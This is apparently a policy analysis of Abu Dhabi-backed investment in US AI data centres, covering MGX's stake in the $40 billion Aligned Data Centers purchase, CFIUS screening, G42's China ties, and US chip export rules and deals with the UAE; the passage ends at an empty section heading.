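# Gulf Capital in the AI Infrastructure Partnership and the US National Security Debate

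## The Gulf investors, the data centres they bought and how Washington screens them

State-backed investors from the Gulf, especially Abu Dhabi, have become major financiers of artificial intelligence in the United States. They hold shares in AI developers and in companies that build data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. One of the largest deals closed on 21 July 2026, when a consortium that includes the Abu Dhabi firm MGX bought the Dallas company Aligned Data Centers at a valuation of about $40 billion.

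Two US authorities oversee this relationship. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies under the Treasury secretary, reviews foreign investment coming into the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced chips. A Gulf investor who buys a data centre in Virginia needs no export licence for chips that stay in the building. Shipping the same chips to Abu Dhabi is subject to BIS's rules but not to CFIUS review.

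Political arguments often link CFIUS review with chip export controls. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, attacked a Commerce decision on chips by pointing to an Emirati investment in the Trump family's crypto company. There may well be a political link, but legally a CFIUS condition on Aligned cannot stop a chip sale, and a refused chip licence cannot undo an acquisition.

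### The AI Infrastructure Partnership

BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, set up the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP) in September 2024 with its unit Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), MGX and Microsoft. Accounts differ on whether the chipmaker Nvidia was also a founder. Aligned Data Centers' announcement of its sale, *AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX, and BlackRock’s Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP)* (2025), lists Nvidia as one, while Tom's Hardware's *Groups including BlackRock, Microsoft, Nvidia, and xAI join forces* reports that it joined later, along with Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The financial anchors include the state investors Kuwait Investment Authority and Singapore's Temasek. Cisco is a technology partner, and GE Vernova and NextEra Energy have agreed to help with power supply.

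AIP wants to raise $30 billion of equity, which with borrowing could support up to $100 billion of investment. In *BlackRock, GIP and MGX in $40bn data centre takeover*, BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, told the Financial Times that the partnership builds specialised data centres and leases them to large technology companies, which can keep the buildings off their balance sheets. These tenants usually decide what runs on the machines.

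MGX has a senior place in the partnership. Fink chairs AIP, and MGX's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, is vice chairman.

### Who owns MGX

The technology investment company MGX launched in March 2024 with two founding partners, according to Economy Middle East's *Abu Dhabi’s Mubadala, G42 launch technology investment company MGX*. They are Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund of the Abu Dhabi government, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI and cloud company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs both MGX and G42.

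Sources disagree on whether Tahnoon also owns MGX. *American National Security for Sale*, a staff report by Senate Banking Committee Democrats that is highly critical of the Trump administration, describes MGX as "owned and controlled" by him. The supporting note cites a Bloomberg company profile and press articles, but no ownership record. In a request for a hearing, Democrats on the same committee instead called MGX "state-backed".

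The best evidence of who owns MGX would be its Form ADV, a disclosure that investment advisers file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Altss' *MGX*, an entry in a directory of investors, confirms that the firm has an adviser record there. The filing's contents are known only second-hand, from Ithildin's *MGX Fund Management Limited*, a page on an anonymous website that summarises the July 2025 filing alongside a good deal of speculation. According to that summary, MGX Group Holding 1 owns at least 75% of MGX's management firm, and two chains of companies lead up from this holding company, one through Mubadala to the government of Abu Dhabi and the other to G42. The direct shareholder from each chain is listed as owning between 50% and 75% of the holding company, which is possible only if each owns exactly half.

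If the summary is accurate, the Democrats' phrase is wrong about ownership, since the government owns half of MGX through Mubadala. The milder description omits that the other half belongs to G42, which The Edge Malaysia places within a $1.5 trillion business empire under Tahnoon's control. Describing MGX as half state-owned, with Tahnoon as chairman and probably in control of the other half, is closer to the evidence than either label.

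### What MGX holds

Besides Aligned, MGX has stakes in the leading American AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*). It is also a partner in Stargate, the $500 billion plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build data centres across the United States. In January 2026 MGX took 15% of the new company that runs TikTok's American business. It also has a stake in a second data-centre provider with ties to OpenAI (Kruppa and Gardizy, *UAE Fund MGX Quietly Becomes One of the Biggest Data Center Financiers*). MGX aims to complete about $10 billion of deals a year, according to Semafor's *The playbook Abu Dhabi’s MGX uses to get exclusive investment opportunities*.

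Much of the money now comes from other investors. Nagraj (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*, reported interest from institutions and private investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. Dina counts regional sovereign funds and global pension funds among the contributors and likens MGX to a global asset manager. The comparison is accurate for the source of the cash but less informative about who makes the decisions. In a fund of this type, the manager normally chooses the investments and votes the shares, and ADGM's *MGX Fund ILP*, the fund's entry in Abu Dhabi's financial register, names MGX Fund Management Limited as manager.

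In February 2026, Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, announced a $3 billion investment in xAI. The Qatar Investment Authority was one of many investors in Anthropic's $13 billion funding round of September 2025.

### The Aligned purchase

The buyers announced the deal on 15 October 2025 and expected to close it in the first half of 2026, but it closed three weeks late. The seller was a group of infrastructure funds under Macquarie Asset Management, which first invested in 2018, when Aligned had two working facilities and 85 megawatts of capacity, according to Milbank (2026), a law firm that worked on the closing. By July 2026 the company had 51 campuses and more than 6.4 gigawatts of capacity, operating or planned (Aligned Data Centers, 2026). Its US sites are mainly in Northern Virginia, Chicago, Dallas, Ohio, Phoenix and Salt Lake City, and it has others in Brazil, Mexico and Chile.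 The consortium committed a further $5 billion for expansion. Al Idrissi told the Financial Times that the world needs roughly 20 gigawatts of new capacity a year, about half of it in the United States.

The $40 billion is an enterprise value, which counts a company's debt as well as its shares, so it does not show how much cash the buyers put in. Aligned Data Centers did not disclose, at announcement or at closing, how AIP, MGX and GIP divide the equity, and press accounts give only hints. Bloomberg's *BlackRock’s GIP Buys Aligned Data Centers in $40 Billion Bet* (2025) describes a group led by GIP, with MGX investing alongside. Kruppa and Gardizy reported that MGX would be the biggest shareholder. These accounts can both be true, since the firm that leads a purchase need not invest the most. MGX also appears in the deal twice, as a direct buyer and as a founder of AIP, so a full count of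 its interest would have to add the two.

### What CFIUS can review, and how the tests apply to Aligned

CFIUS works under a statute that Congress broadened in 2018 and under Treasury regulations. The committee first asks whether a foreign person is gaining control of a US business. Control means the power, whether or not it is used, to decide important matters for a company, such as selling its main assets, closing facilities, setting budgets or appointing senior officers. A majority of the votes gives an investor control. A large minority stake can also do so when the other holdings are scattered, as can board seats, special shares, contracts or an understanding among shareholders to act together. Ordinary protections for a minority investor, such as a veto on bankruptcy or a right against dilution, do not amount to control on their own.

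Aligned is plainly a US business and MGX a foreign person. The consortium controls Aligned because it bought all the equity. Whether MGX itself has control depends on a shareholder agreement that the parties have not released. CFIUS could well find that it does if MGX is the biggest shareholder and can block the annual budget or the choice of chief executive. It probably would not if GIP runs the company and MGX has only the usual minority protections. The consortium's state investors belong to different governments (Kuwait, Singapore and the UAE), so CFIUS would look for an agreement among them before treating their votes as one block.

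Without control, CFIUS can still review some smaller stakes. Two things must be true. The investor must obtain access to non-public technical information, a board or observer seat, or a say in substantive decisions about the sensitive side of the business. And the target must fall into one of three groups, companies that

- develop or make critical technologies, mostly items under export control;
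- own or operate certain listed kinds of critical infrastructure; or
- hold sensitive personal data on Americans.

Aligned fits the screening categories less obviously than its importance to AI would suggest. Its tenants own the chips in its data centres, and housing a controlled chip is different from designing or making one. Aligned's cooling patents would count only if export rules covered that technology in the relevant way. The data centres on the infrastructure list are those at the landing points of undersea cables, and Aligned's main US markets are mostly far inland. Other entries on the list, or the personal data on tenants' servers, might bring the company into one of these categories, depending on the particular sites and contracts.

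Most filings are voluntary, but a state-backed investor must file at least 30 days before closing if it acquires at least 25% of the votes in a company from one of the three groups and a single foreign government holds at least 49% of the investor. For a fund, the 49% threshold applies to the government's share of the general partner, the entity that runs the fund, so outside money of the kind MGX has raised does not dilute that share. Holdings by regional governments such as Abu Dhabi's count. When a parent owns at least half of a company, CFIUS treats the parent's interest as 100%. Based on the ownership chain that Ithildin gives, MGX would meet the 49% threshold. It is unclear whether MGX acquired at least 25% of Aligned's votes or whether Aligned belongs to one of the three groups, so it is also unclear whether MGX had to file.

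Even so, a voluntary filing would have been prudent with a $40 billion asset at stake. CFIUS can review a deal it has never cleared years after closing, while a cleared deal is normally safe from later challenge.

After a full filing, CFIUS has 45 days for a review and may take another 45 for an investigation, with a short extension in exceptional cases. It can clear the deal, with or without conditions, or send it to the president, who alone can prohibit it. For a data-centre company, the conditions might bar the foreign investor from server halls and customer records, require US citizens in security posts, reserve some board decisions for American directors, or bring in an outside monitor. CFIUS can also press an investor to sell part of its stake. Aligned Data Centers promised at closing that its management would stay and that it would keep its "operational independence". Unlike CFIUS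 conditions, which carry penalties if breached, these are commercial assurances that the owners can change.

The parties' public statements do not establish whether CFIUS reviewed or cleared the purchase. Aligned Data Centers said the deal was subject to regulatory approvals but did not list them. BNamericas' *Brazil greenlights US$40bn Aligned Data Centers deal* (2026) reports that Brazil gave one of these approvals. The closing announcement does not mention CFIUS. Milbank's team for Wren House, the Kuwait Investment Authority's infrastructure arm, included a national security partner. This is weak evidence of a CFIUS review, because such lawyers also advise on whether to file.

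One would also expect silence after a clearance, because the law makes filings confidential and the public usually hears of an outcome from the companies. The chip designer Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared G42's investment in it, but Cerebras was preparing to sell shares to the public and the review had delayed its plans. Aligned's owners had no such reason to announce a clearance.

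### The fast track for known investors

In February 2025 a presidential memorandum, the America First Investment Policy, ordered a faster process for investors from allied and partner countries, provided they kept their distance from foreign adversaries, including China. The Treasury announced a pilot of this process on 8 May 2025. It mainly lets investors who frequently come before CFIUS submit information on their owners and governance before they have a deal to file, so officials already have that information when each review begins. The pilot does not change the tests for control or the power to block a deal.

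By January 2026 the UAE had formally welcomed the pilot in a joint statement with the State Department. Senate Banking Democrats cite the statement, but they name no investor that the Treasury has admitted to the pilot and do not connect it with Aligned. It is therefore unclear how far the programme has moved beyond a pilot, or whether MGX benefits from it.

The practical case for it is strong but limited. A fund that does $10 billion of deals a year should not have to explain the same ownership chain each time, and officials who skip that step can spend longer on unfamiliar buyers. Speed also matters to sellers, who may prefer a lower bid that closes on time. The industry also wants the money. The analyst Patrick Moorhead called the capital that AI requires "astronomical" in Newsio's *The Abu Dhabi investor that’s funding AI while trying to save TikTok*, and the venture capitalist Bradley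 Tusk expected other venture capitalists to accept MGX readily in a hard fundraising market.

Senate Banking Democrats object to how the pilot came about. They write that the UAE had long lobbied for faster approvals, and that the Treasury acted within about a week of news that MGX had used the Trump family company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. The presidential memorandum had already ordered a fast track more than two months earlier, which weakens the timing as evidence. The lobbying is stronger evidence, though governments routinely lobby for easier access.

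A better objection is that advance disclosure shows officials who is behind MGX, but not what MGX gets in a given deal. Its backers include G42, whose past ties to China are the main reason for doubt about MGX. In the Aligned purchase, officials can learn MGX's share of the votes, its vetoes and its access to sites and customer information only from the contracts for that deal.

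## G42's ties to China and the risk that US technology gets there

Before MGX launched, US officials feared that G42 would let American technology reach China. Export-control lawyers call this diversion, which means that controlled technology passes to a user or country the export approval did not cover.

### How technology could reach China

The simplest form of diversion is smuggling, in which a company buys servers for, say, a data centre in Abu Dhabi and resells some of them to China. Inspectors can catch this by comparing the machines on site with the shipping records, if they visit often enough. Researchers from CSIS, a Washington think tank, visited the UAE in late 2024. Their study, *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, reports that G42 said it followed licence requirements that included inspections, record-keeping and notifying BIS of any breach.

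A Chinese company can rent computing power over a network without any chips being moved, so an inspector who counts the servers would find nothing missing. The evidence would be in contracts, payments and usage logs, but a customer can hide a Chinese parent behind a company registered elsewhere. The main safeguard is therefore checking each customer's identity and ownership. For chip sales to China itself, licence terms in the Federal Register require the applicant to list remote users from China and several other countries, but a buyer that needs no licence files no such application. Encryption also makes it harder to monitor customers in Abu Dhabi. G42's cloud arm, Core42, told CSIS that its software makes customers' data unreadable to foreign governments, including a US government using its legal powers over American cloud providers. US officials might therefore learn a customer's name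 but be unable to see what it was doing.

Staff or business partners might also copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) or pass on software and engineering methods. Access logs and limits on outgoing traffic can expose the theft of a large file, but they do little to detect an engineer explaining a technique to a partner. That kind of leak usually comes to light through an informant or an intelligence service. Encryption, staff vetting and control by a trusted operator reduce the risk of leaks, but no inspection can rule them out.

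### The evidence on G42

Most of the evidence of G42's commercial ties to China comes from the company itself. It told CSIS that it had held shares in the Chinese technology firms ByteDance, xFusion and Honor, and that its data centres had contained Chinese hardware, some of it from Huawei, the telecoms company under US sanctions. Senate Banking Democrats cite the New York Times on G42's close relationship with the Chinese genomics company BGI, and note that Washington has blacklisted both BGI and Huawei. The worry is that a supplier who installs and maintains equipment may gain access to the systems beside it, though buying Huawei equipment does not in itself send American technology to China.

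A New York Times investigation in November 2023 drew on intelligence officials' concerns. According to NBC DFW's *The Middle East Microsoft, OpenAI partner mired in national security controversy*, officials worried that sensitive American technology and data could reach China through G42's partnerships, particularly the one with Huawei. Press reports that month also said G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had once run a social media app that US intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati spying tool. That bears on Xiao's trustworthiness, but the spying was for Abu Dhabi, not Beijing.

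The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party then asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42. The request made an allegation and called for an inquiry, but it was not a finding. Senate Banking Democrats write that G42 came under evaluation for BIS's Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence for US goods. In July 2026, however, Commerce let G42 and Core42 receive AI chips without a licence, as Freifeld reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

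The most serious claim also comes from unnamed sources. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that US agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had given Huawei technology that China then used to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. According to Middle East Eye's summary, *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, the technology included software to optimise a missile's flight, and it was unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use it. The UAE may not have broken any law.

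Accounts differ on whose technology it was. Senate Banking Democrats call it American, but the Financial Times headline in their notes refers to "UAE technology". FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a policy brief from a Washington think tank that wants the report to slow chip exports to the Gulf, describes it only as flight software. If G42 developed the software itself, the transfer did not divert a US export, but it would still be a strong reason for caution because G42 would have given Huawei something of military value. The episode dates from 2022 or earlier, before G42 announced its break with China, so it cannot show whether the break has held.

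A Wall Street Journal report of July 2026 is more favourable to G42. As The Jerusalem Post recounts it, the CIA sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to judge whether the company could be trusted. Gannon examined its leaders, partners and security, and gradually became the person who told Emirati officials what changes Washington wanted. The operation eased suspicions among US intelligence officials. Gannon's two roles were in tension, since he was assessing G42 while helping it to qualify. Even so, US intelligence had examined the company closely and had not rejected it.

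### G42's break with China and the Lunate transfer

When the New York Times investigation appeared, Xiao said he had not finished reading it, according to a Fortune headline that Senate Banking Democrats cite. Another G42 executive told CSIS that the company was not the target of US controls but "just collateral damage" in the contest with China. The changes G42 made support its case better than these remarks do. In December 2023, Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 could not work with both sides and would have to give up its Chinese partners.

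G42 says it scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though one of its representatives admitted to CSIS that much of the equipment had already lost a good deal of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff visited G42's sites and saw workers remove and discard Huawei machines. This is the best support for G42's case because it comes from outside the company, although Microsoft had a commercial interest in a good result.

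The sale of the Chinese shares is less convincing. G42 says it sold its stakes in ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023, and in February 2024 its investment arm, 42X Fund, said it had exited all its investments in China. Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the House China committee, called this a "welcome first step". In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over G42's China fund. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees both G42 and Lunate. CSIS judged the change closer to a reorganisation than a true divestment.

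That judgement seems right. The transfer moved the shares from G42 to another firm under the same man, so if Washington wanted the people who run G42 to give up their business interest in Chinese technology, the transfer did not achieve that. The shareholding is much weaker evidence that US technology is being diverted to China. A passive shareholder in ByteDance does not send it chips, but the investment maintains a relationship that might later lead to favours. CSIS also points to a Lunate index fund with more than half its money in Alibaba, Meituan and Xiaomi, but an index fund hardly creates a relationship with the companies it holds.

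Other Emirati companies made no comparable break. The state-owned telecoms group e& has worked with both Huawei and Microsoft on cloud networks, and in February 2024 it signed an agreement with Huawei that included data centres. CSIS listed e& as the owner of 40% of Khazna, which was building Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE, and G42 as the owner of the rest. Emirati officials promised CSIS a break with China in AI, but one called a complete break "anathema". China is the UAE's largest trading partner, and the two countries' air forces trained together in Xinjiang in July 2024. After Washington approved chips for G42 in late 2025, a former senior US official told Middle East Eye that the UAE was unlikely to be loyal to the United States. The official was giving an opinion about the country's alignment and did not identify any chips that had been diverted.

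### Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, after G42 had begun to cut its Chinese ties. The deal came with a binding assurance agreement, which the companies developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also joined G42's board. CSIS, citing Semafor, reports that the terms bar G42 from using Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance and require it to get Microsoft's permission before sharing the technology with other governments or armed forces. The data centres Microsoft operates use military-grade encryption, and contractors for the US Defense Department test them for weaknesses that China could exploit.

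House committee chairs still objected, and critics in Congress and the security agencies warned that advanced chips and AI systems have military and intelligence uses, so any transfer to a country with commercial ties to China was a risk. Supporters replied that a refusal would push Abu Dhabi towards Beijing. Emirati officials partly supported this argument when they told CSIS that the American lead in technology was their main reason for leaving Chinese suppliers. Their explanation also implies that their commitment could weaken if China caught up.

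The deal changed under this pressure. Microsoft had first planned to transfer advanced chips and intellectual property to G42. By late 2024, it planned to lease its AI products to the company instead, according to a Politico report cited by NBC DFW. Leasing at least partly addresses every route by which the technology could reach China, because Microsoft keeps the hardware, manages the accounts and can cut off service. The US government reportedly approved chip exports to a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE late that year.

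It is harder to say how much protection the other safeguards add. G42 told CSIS that it had adopted more than 100 controls from a US government security standard and gave extra scrutiny to customers who train the most advanced models. Many of these measures looked to CSIS like ordinary commercial practice, and without technical detail it could not tell whether they would stop a state's spies. G42 complained that compliance was so expensive that it was losing customers to less careful competitors. This suggests that the rules constrained G42 somewhat and that it had a reason to want them relaxed.

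Microsoft's supervision also covers only part of what G42 wants to build. The three data centres under construction for Microsoft when CSIS visited would hold the equivalent of nearly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. G42 wanted 10 to 100 times as much capacity, with other partners if necessary.

### The Cerebras review

G42 was both an investor in and the largest customer of Cerebras, which competes with Nvidia in AI chips. A CFIUS review of G42's stake delayed Cerebras's share sale. The committee cleared the stake on 31 March 2025.

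The main risk of an investment in a chip designer is a leak of knowledge, since the investor might learn how the chips work. The investor might also influence where the company sells them. Cerebras's products are subject to export controls too, so the company falls much more clearly within CFIUS's concerns than a data-centre landlord like Aligned. Senate Banking Democrats say the clearance favoured the UAE despite G42's record. It is equally possible that CFIUS examined the record and found the stake tolerable, perhaps on conditions. Neither reading can be confirmed without the terms of the clearance. Cerebras has since planned a supercomputer in Abu Dhabi, but export law governs the shipment of chips there.

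### Why the concern extends to MGX

The reports about Huawei and the missiles concern G42 and do not name MGX as a channel. The case against MGX is that it shares a chairman with G42, which probably owns half of it. A director MGX appoints to an American company's board could receive confidential plans that would interest G42. The Lunate transfer somewhat strengthens this case because it shows that assets can move between Tahnoon's firms, so a promise that binds only G42 offers limited assurance.

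Aligned's tenants own the chips and decide who may log in. MGX is a shareholder in their landlord, so it has no password to the servers and normally never sees model weights. Anyone shipping the chips to China would have to remove them from a guarded US site and evade US export law. MGX might still see building plans, power use, customer contracts and expansion schedules, and it might influence the choice of staff or contractors with access to the site. Both the information and the influence create openings for espionage, but CFIUS can narrow them with conditions on access.

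In Abu Dhabi, G42 can both own the chips and, as operator, decide which customers may use them. US officials need Emirati cooperation to inspect the site, and a dishonest operator would control many of the records they asked for. A stake in Aligned gives MGX much less opportunity to divert US technology than G42 has in Abu Dhabi.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until recently, US export controls did not cover providing computing power over a network. BIS stated this in 2009 and again in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent chips abroad that it could not lawfully import. Buying the chips abroad did not avoid the controls, because exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered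 companies anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, narrows the gap in export controls on rented computing power. The rule requires a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country. This requirement applies when the supplier knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The bureau will decide applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt.

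Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the licence threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. CSIS estimated that one of Microsoft's 30-megawatt sites in the UAE would hold about 15,000. A Chinese customer could therefore use around a twentieth of such a site before the licence requirement applied. Operators cannot avoid the requirement by spreading the work over several buildings, because the rule adds up the capacity of data centres that function as one network.

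The rule's control on remote access covers the UAE, since it applies to data centres "wherever located" and has no evident exemption for Emirati sites. The rule separately requires licences for shipments to particular countries. BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to those countries, but not the UAE, which it had moved out of a restricted group in July, as reported in Anadolu Agency's *ABD Ticaret Bakanlığı BAE'ye yönelik ihracat kontrollerini hafifletiyor* (2026). The likely result is that G42 can still receive chips for its own use or for American customers without a licence, but would need one to serve a Chinese company on a large scale.

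An operator that already has the chips and later begins to provide significant computing power to a Chinese company must also apply for a licence itself. Data centres that did so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on the operator. If G42 failed to identify a customer's Chinese parent, or chose not to, BIS would have to find out from logs, informants or intelligence.

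The rule largely does not cover leaks of knowledge. It also removes the export classification for model weights that the Biden administration introduced in January 2025, though the government never enforced that classification. The rule does not clearly cover Aligned's buildings in the United States either, since it applies only to exports and transfers abroad.

For the UAE, the penalties may matter more than the licence form. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export controls, and that it could put the companies involved on the Entity List. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The Treasury, which leads CFIUS, therefore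 also helped draft the control on who may use chips in Abu Dhabi.

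## Chips for investment: the US-UAE agreements and the Abu Dhabi campus

G42 can now buy advanced chips without a licence because Washington and Abu Dhabi struck a bargain. The UAE gets the chips, and in return it protects the technology and pays for data centres in the United States. The previous US administration had instead tried to cap the number of chips that most countries could buy.

### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

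Exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE since 2023. The Biden administration granted some licences after months of negotiation, and in its last week in office it issued a general scheme, the AI diffusion rule. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025) describes the rule's three tiers: eighteen allies could buy without limit, adversaries such as China remained shut out, and all other countries faced a cap. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* places the UAE in neither the top nor the bottom tier, so it was in the capped group, along with India and almost two dozen NATO members.

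The cap was about 50,000 advanced chips per country through 2027, and a government could double it by signing a security agreement with Washington. A vetted local company could buy up to 320,000 over two years, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and these chips did not count towards the national cap. Winter-Levy gives G42 as an example of a possible applicant. American cloud companies could get blanket permission to build in countries like the UAE, but they had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one capped country. The aim was to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States.

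The Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries, and promised a replacement. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that there would be no replacement. The withdrawal removed the ceiling on chip sales to the UAE, but the 2023 licence requirement stayed in force, so each sale still needed permission.

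### The May 2025 framework

On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* promises a 1-gigawatt data centre as part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and easier entry for Emirati funds investing in the United States. A second department release, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), adds that G42 will build the campus and American companies will help operate it. The computing power is reserved for the big US cloud companies and other approved cloud providers.

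The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) describes the investment side of the bargain. The UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" US data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. It also promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent diversion.

The chip figures come only from press reports. A Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2025) described a draft that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least through 2027 and perhaps until 2030. G42 would get 20%, or 100,000 a year, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would get the rest. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), a Bloomberg story, gives the same annual total and estimates that G42 could buy the equivalent of 1 million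 to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal, roughly three to five times what the diffusion rule would have allowed a vetted local company.

SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* went too far in calling the quota guaranteed. Reuters' sources said the draft could still change, and MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* noted that the official statements did not specify any chips.

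The matching requirement in the draft that Reuters described also differs from the published one. Under the draft, G42 itself had to build a similar facility in the United States for each one it built in the UAE. The published commitment applies to the UAE as a whole, which can meet it through financing alone.

### Whether Aligned counts towards the match

The published terms leave unclear whether spending by AIP, or the purchase of Aligned, counts towards the match. The White House mentioned neither and did not explain how the commitment would be measured. Read literally, "invest in" covers MGX's stake in Aligned.

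If all of Aligned's capacity counted toward the match, the UAE could meet its whole commitment just by joining other investors in buying one existing company. Aligned has 6.4 gigawatts of operating and planned capacity, some of it in Latin America, which exceeds the 5 gigawatts planned for Abu Dhabi. The consortium's further $5 billion for expansion fits the purpose of the match better because it funds new capacity. A strict count would include only new US capacity, in proportion to the Emirati share of the money, but MGX's share is not public.

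US officials have counted Emirati investment loosely. The White House put the UAE's direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023. In July 2026 BIS valued it at more than $1 trillion, a figure that probably includes much of the ten-year, $1.4 trillion pledge the UAE made in March 2025.

### From the announcement to the first shipments

The presidents unveiled the campus before officials had settled the safeguards. One of Reuters' sources said a working group would later define which chips counted as advanced and draw up the security requirements. The framework allowed 30 days, until mid-June 2025, to set up a group to implement it. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025) reported in September that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were discussing space on the campus but none had signed.

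In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for G42, alongside an approval for the Saudi company Humain. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), a critical analysis, reports that Commerce first pressed the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges and then attached security and reporting conditions. The G42 approval amounted to 35% of the company's reported yearly share of chips and 7% of the UAE's reported yearly total.

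Just Security estimates that the approved chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, which works out to about 2.9 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, G42's reported 100,000 chips a year would need about 290 megawatts, and the full 500,000 about 1.4 gigawatts. Three years of chips at the full quota would need about 4.3 gigawatts, close to the campus's planned capacity. This makes the press figure more credible, though neither government has confirmed it.

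Sources differ on the size of the campus's first phase. One version of the UAE Embassy's page *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives 500 megawatts coming online in 2026, while another gives 200. The smaller figure has better support. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* used it in May 2025, and EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* repeated it in October 2026 for Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt cluster within the campus. G42's approved chips would fill half of a 200-megawatt phase or a fifth of a 500-megawatt one.

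The ambassador confirmed in May 2026 that a first batch of Nvidia chips had arrived, but did not say how many. According to Just Security, G42 had received nothing more by the time the rules changed in July.

### The July 2026 rule

The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* took effect on 10 July 2026. It moves the UAE out of two groups of countries that face tighter controls over chemical, biological and missile technology, and into Country Group A:5, which includes many close US allies. Membership gives most countries in the group access to a licence exception for a wide range of military and dual-use goods, but in the UAE only approved organisations can use it.

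Advanced chips still need a licence unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list covers

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
- G42 and Core42, for chips but not for the wider licence exception;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Just Security describes the result as "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42, whereas Morgan Lewis writes that the rule does not generally ease chip exports to the UAE. Both descriptions are fair, since the rule does not help unlisted Emirati companies, while the companies most likely to fill the campus are listed and face no limit on the quantity of chips. Listed companies remain subject to separate controls on dangerous uses and users, which now include the November rule on remote access.

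MGX is not on the list, and its partial state ownership does not exempt it because the exemption for the government excludes state-owned companies. It must still apply for a licence for each export, but BIS writes in the rule's introduction that it "intends to favorably review" applications involving MGX for chips and servers going to the UAE. MGX could also ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary would have 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. BIS gave no reason for treating MGX differently from G42.

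The new status could also affect who must notify CFIUS. Some foreign investors must notify the committee before buying into a company whose technology would need an export licence to reach them. Morgan Lewis points out that an investor eligible for the wider licence exception may be exempt. For now, this exemption seems to help only the UAE government, since G42 cannot use the exception and MGX is not listed.

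### G42's deadline to become American

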